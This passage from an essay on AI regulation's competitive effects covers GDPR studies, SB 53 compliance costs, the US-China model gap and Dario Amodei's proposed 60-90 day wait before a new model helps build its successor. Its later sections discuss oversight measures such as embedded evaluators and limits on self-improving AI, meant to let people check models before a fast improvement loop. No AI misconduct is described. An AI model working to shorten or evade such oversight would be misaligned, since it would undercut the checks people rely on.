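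In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg recorded which outside vendors more than 27,000 leading websites used for services such as advertising and measuring traffic. In the week after GDPR enforcement began, websites used 15% fewer vendors for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to keep the biggest vendors, including those owned by Google and Facebook, and concentration among vendors rose by 17%. Both changes had disappeared overall by the end of 2018, but the effect lasted among advertising vendors, which regulators watched most closely.

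Google and Facebook are both American, so a European rule that covered everyone strengthened two foreign companies in Europe. In the example, the rule instead protects the company with the most sales in the regulated market. The results differ because of scale. Google and Facebook could spread the cost over enormous European sales, and websites may have trusted large vendors to comply.

The evidence on investment fits the handicap objection better. Jia, Jin and Wagman compared venture investment in EU and American technology companies in *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation on Technology Venture Investment* (2021). In their 2018 working paper, weekly deals for EU companies fell by 17.6% relative to American ones after the law took effect, and the average amount raised per deal fell by 39.6%. A Boston start-up with European users had the same legal duties as a Berlin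 one. But a Berlin start-up usually finds its first customers in Europe, so it is in A's position, while the Boston one can stay out of Europe until it is large enough to afford compliance.

The comparison probably overstates the damage to Europe. If investors moved money from European start-ups to American ones, the comparison counts that money twice, as a European loss and an American gain. The study also covers only the first months after the law took effect, when investors knew least about how regulators would apply it.

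The EU's privacy law, the GDPR, also reduced the profits of foreign companies that sold there. *Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance* (Chen, Frey and Presidente, 2022) compared companies across 61 countries by how much their industries sold to the EU. Exposure to the GDPR cut profits by about 8% and sales by about 2%. Small technology companies were hurt most, while the largest ones had no significant loss.

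These studies support the view that a market-based rule reaches foreign companies, and they also show that small and local firms bear more of the burden than large ones. How much carries over to AI depends on the law:

- The GDPR covers almost every company that handles personal data. SB 53 has few duties for developers with under $500 million in revenue, so a mass disappearance of small products is unlikely. The result on apps is more relevant to standards for all AI companies, such as those in Newsom's recommendations.
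- The GDPR limits the use of data, which advertising companies need to earn money. SB 53 requires documents and reports and does not restrict what a model can learn or do.
- The GDPR's fines go up to 4% of worldwide turnover. SB 53's largest fine is a fixed $1 million, which gives a marginal seller less reason to leave.
- A hospital choosing a chatbot may behave as websites did and prefer a large supplier that it trusts to comply. That would favour OpenAI or Google over Moonshot, and also over a small American laboratory.

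None of the studies measured how quickly companies improved their technology relative to foreign rivals, so they provide good evidence about entry, investment and sales but only indirect evidence about a lead in capability.

### Estimates of what compliance costs

The $50 million in the example is probably far more than SB 53 costs developers. The legislature's fiscal committees examined what the act would cost state agencies, but there is no comparable official estimate for developers. The nearest federal figure is for a similar rule that the US Commerce Department proposed in September 2024, which would require companies training models above 10^26 operations to file quarterly reports that include their safety test results. The department estimated that this would take all of the companies together about 5,000 hours a year, which comes to $1 million at $200 an hour.

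That figure is likely too low for SB 53, because the act also requires a company to follow its framework, which means paying for security and risk assessments. If a developer hired 20 people for this at $500,000 a year each, it would spend $10 million a year. That is 2% of revenue for a company just over the act's revenue threshold, and 0.1% of spending for a laboratory that spends $10 billion a year. If progress slowed in proportion to the money diverted, the laboratory would fall behind by about nine hours a year.

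Most laboratories did much of this work before the act, so the additional cost is smaller still. Annual audits in Illinois will add to that cost. SB 1047 would have cost more because it required testing and safeguards and could have stopped a release. A blocked release might have cost far more than the paperwork.

More estimates exist for the EU's AI Act, and they differ widely. In its 2021 proposal, the European Commission estimated that the supplier of a typical high-risk system worth €170,000 would pay €6,000 to €7,000 to comply and another €3,000 to €7,500 for checks, or 5% to 9% of the system's value in total. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank sceptical of regulation, put the act's total cost at €31 billion over five years in *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (2021), and predicted that AI investment in Europe would fall by almost 20%.

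The Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), which had worked on the cost study for the Commission, replied that the Center had misread the figures. CEPS said the study's highest cost, 17% of investment in a system, applied only to companies that had none of the required practices in place, whereas the Center had treated it as typical.

Neither estimate is very informative about frontier models, because both concern high-risk uses such as medical devices or hiring. Documenting a frontier model costs roughly the same whether it has a thousand customers or a hundred million, so large developers can spread the cost over many more sales. As in the example, this gives a developer with large European sales an advantage over a new entrant, wherever the entrant is based.

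### The gap between American and Chinese models

A foreign developer that sells nothing in the regulated market has no such costs. It can train a larger model, use it in its own research and publish the weights, and in practice neither California nor Brussels can stop it. If it would have earned little in those markets anyway, a market-based rule does not reduce its research budget. It also gains nothing from a rule that applies only at release, because its American rivals can still train and use unreleased models without waiting. Such a rule slows a laboratory's research only indirectly, through lost or delayed revenue.

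Chinese laboratories also have legal duties when they serve customers at home. Under China's Interim Measures, a company must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm if it offers the public a service that could influence public opinion. Regulators have used this system largely to control political content, and it does not apply to a model that a laboratory keeps for its own research.

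The US lead over China is easier to measure in time than in benchmark points. Every model at the frontier of Epoch AI's capability index since 2023 has come from the United States. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to fourteen. A separate Epoch AI comparison, published in May 2026, found that the best open-weight models, many of which are Chinese, had trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January.

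Estimates in percentages vary more. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported Bloomberg Intelligence estimates that put the gap at 10–15% over the previous year, 9% in May and 6% in June. Stanford's AI Index put it at 2.7% in April, according to Caixin Global (2026). In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, put it at around 3% and called that the lowest on record. A percentage depends on which tests an index includes and how it scores them, so 2.7% in one index and 6% in another do not mean that the gap doubled.

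The choice of tests matters even for a single model. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) compared Kimi K3 with American models on 35 benchmarks published by its developer, Moonshot. Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. Developers have some freedom to publish the tests that suit their models, so even a fair count on that list may flatter the model.

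By late November the reported trend had reversed. In *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) wrote that the gap could be up to nine months and that Chinese laboratories were under pressure from export controls, immature Chinese chip systems and a crackdown on distillation. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote the same month that American laboratories were rarely more than six to twelve months ahead. The best estimate for late 2026 is therefore between four months and a year, with the gap probably smallest in coding.

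It is hard to trace any change in this gap to AI safety rules. SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and the gap in Bloomberg Intelligence's figures shrank by June, which fits the handicap objection. But Epoch AI's measure had already ranged between four and fourteen months, mostly before any American frontier law was in force, and an extra cost of a few million dollars could not account for swings of that size. All the leading American laboratories also came under SB 53 at the same time, so there is no comparable American laboratory outside the law to measure them against.

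Other factors affect the lead more. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) calculates that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. The shortage of computing, which is partly due to American export controls, holds the Chinese companies back, while distillation and more efficient training methods help them catch up. If government action has changed the lead, export controls are a much more plausible cause than rules on safety frameworks, and they have lengthened it.

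The indexes also mostly compare models that people outside the laboratories can use. Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until its safeguards against misuse improve, according to *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026). Such a pause can shrink the published gap while the company's researchers remain as far ahead as before. A law that delayed releases would have the same effect on the indexes. The smaller gap would be real for sales, because customers can only buy what companies release.

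### Amodei's waiting period

Disclosure rules have little effect on how fast a laboratory can improve its models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, Amodei proposed federal legislation meant to slow that improvement. It has five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators working inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and limits on the pace of frontier development more generally. According to Parekh, the rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, and the risk assessments would begin when a company started training a model or using it internally. Testers could block internal training as well as a release.

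Under the speed limit, a company that trains a significantly more capable model would have to wait before using it to help build the next one. Amodei recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). The aim is to prevent a loop in which each model quickly produces a better successor, before people can check what the models are doing.

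The time a laboratory loses by waiting to use a new model depends on how much faster the model makes research. During a wait of W days, researchers continue with the previous model. If the new model would have made them g times as fast, they could have done the same work in W/g days, so they lose W − W/g days. With a 60-day wait, the laboratory loses about five and a half days if the model speeds up research by a tenth, and 30 days if it doubles the speed. The wait therefore slows research more as AI contributes more to it, which is what Amodei wants.

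This lost time could be large compared with the lead. A laboratory that trained two such models a year, each making research one and a half times as fast, would lose 40 days a year. A Chinese rival that improved at the same pace without waiting would close nearly a fifth of a seven-month lead each year. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI help, but that figure covers all help from AI, and a single new model would add less.

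*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses a detailed model of accelerating AI research from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. ASI is artificial superintelligence, or AI far more capable than people. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed its arrival by 126 days, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. Gould and Bostock concluded that the proposals would not provide the extra year or two that Amodei had hoped for. For anyone worried about China, though, 126 days is a long time, because it is more than half of a seven-month lead. Both figures come from one model of a process that nobody has yet observed, and they would change with the model's assumptions about how quickly AI speeds up research.

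The wait would apply to development, regardless of who the customers were. An American laboratory would have to wait even if it never sold the model, while a laboratory in Hangzhou would not. The handicap objection therefore applies to the wait but not to SB 53's transparency report.

Congress could try to make the wait a market-based rule by forbidding the sale in the United States of any model whose developer had not observed the waiting period when building it. Proposition 12 similarly forbids the sale of pork from pigs kept in small pens. A foreign laboratory with valuable American customers would then have a reason to wait. But a laboratory with few or none would carry on without waiting, and an inspector would have trouble finding out what a laboratory in Hangzhou had done with its unreleased models. Amodei's embedded evaluators could check this at Anthropic, but a Chinese laboratory,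 and probably Beijing, would have to agree to let them in.

Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a shorter wait than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommended. Once it has trained a frontier-advancing model, the company holds off for 14 days before using it in research meant to improve later models, although safety and security work can continue. It also delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The Straits Times attributed the shorter wait to competitive pressure. A company that waits alone loses ground to both American and Chinese rivals, and a federal rule would prevent only the loss to American ones.

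According to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei answers the objection about China by arguing that the United States has other ways to slow China down and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. He supports three bills that would tighten chip controls and wants Washington to seek coordination with China on safety. He rejects a pause partly because it might let authoritarian states build advanced AI first.

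In his September essay, Amodei wrote that an extra year or two before critical capabilities arrived could greatly reduce the risk. A lead of six to twelve months is too short to provide that much time on its own. Tighter export controls would have to lengthen it, or China would have to slow down as well.

Critics who want a longer slowdown draw the second conclusion. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), written for the AI Futures Project, argues that making the risk very small would take many years and that the American lead is much shorter than that, so an international agreement is probably necessary. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible to show China that the United States was serious, and then negotiate. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) calls the 14-day wait wholly inadequate.

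How much the handicap objection matters depends on how much time safety research needs, and Lifland and Amodei disagree about that. If a few months are enough, the United States could use up part of its lead and still finish first. If many years are necessary, a domestic rule can provide them only if China cooperates or the United States loses its lead. Under Lifland's plan, if China seemed determined to race regardless, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without losing, while trying to slow China by other means.
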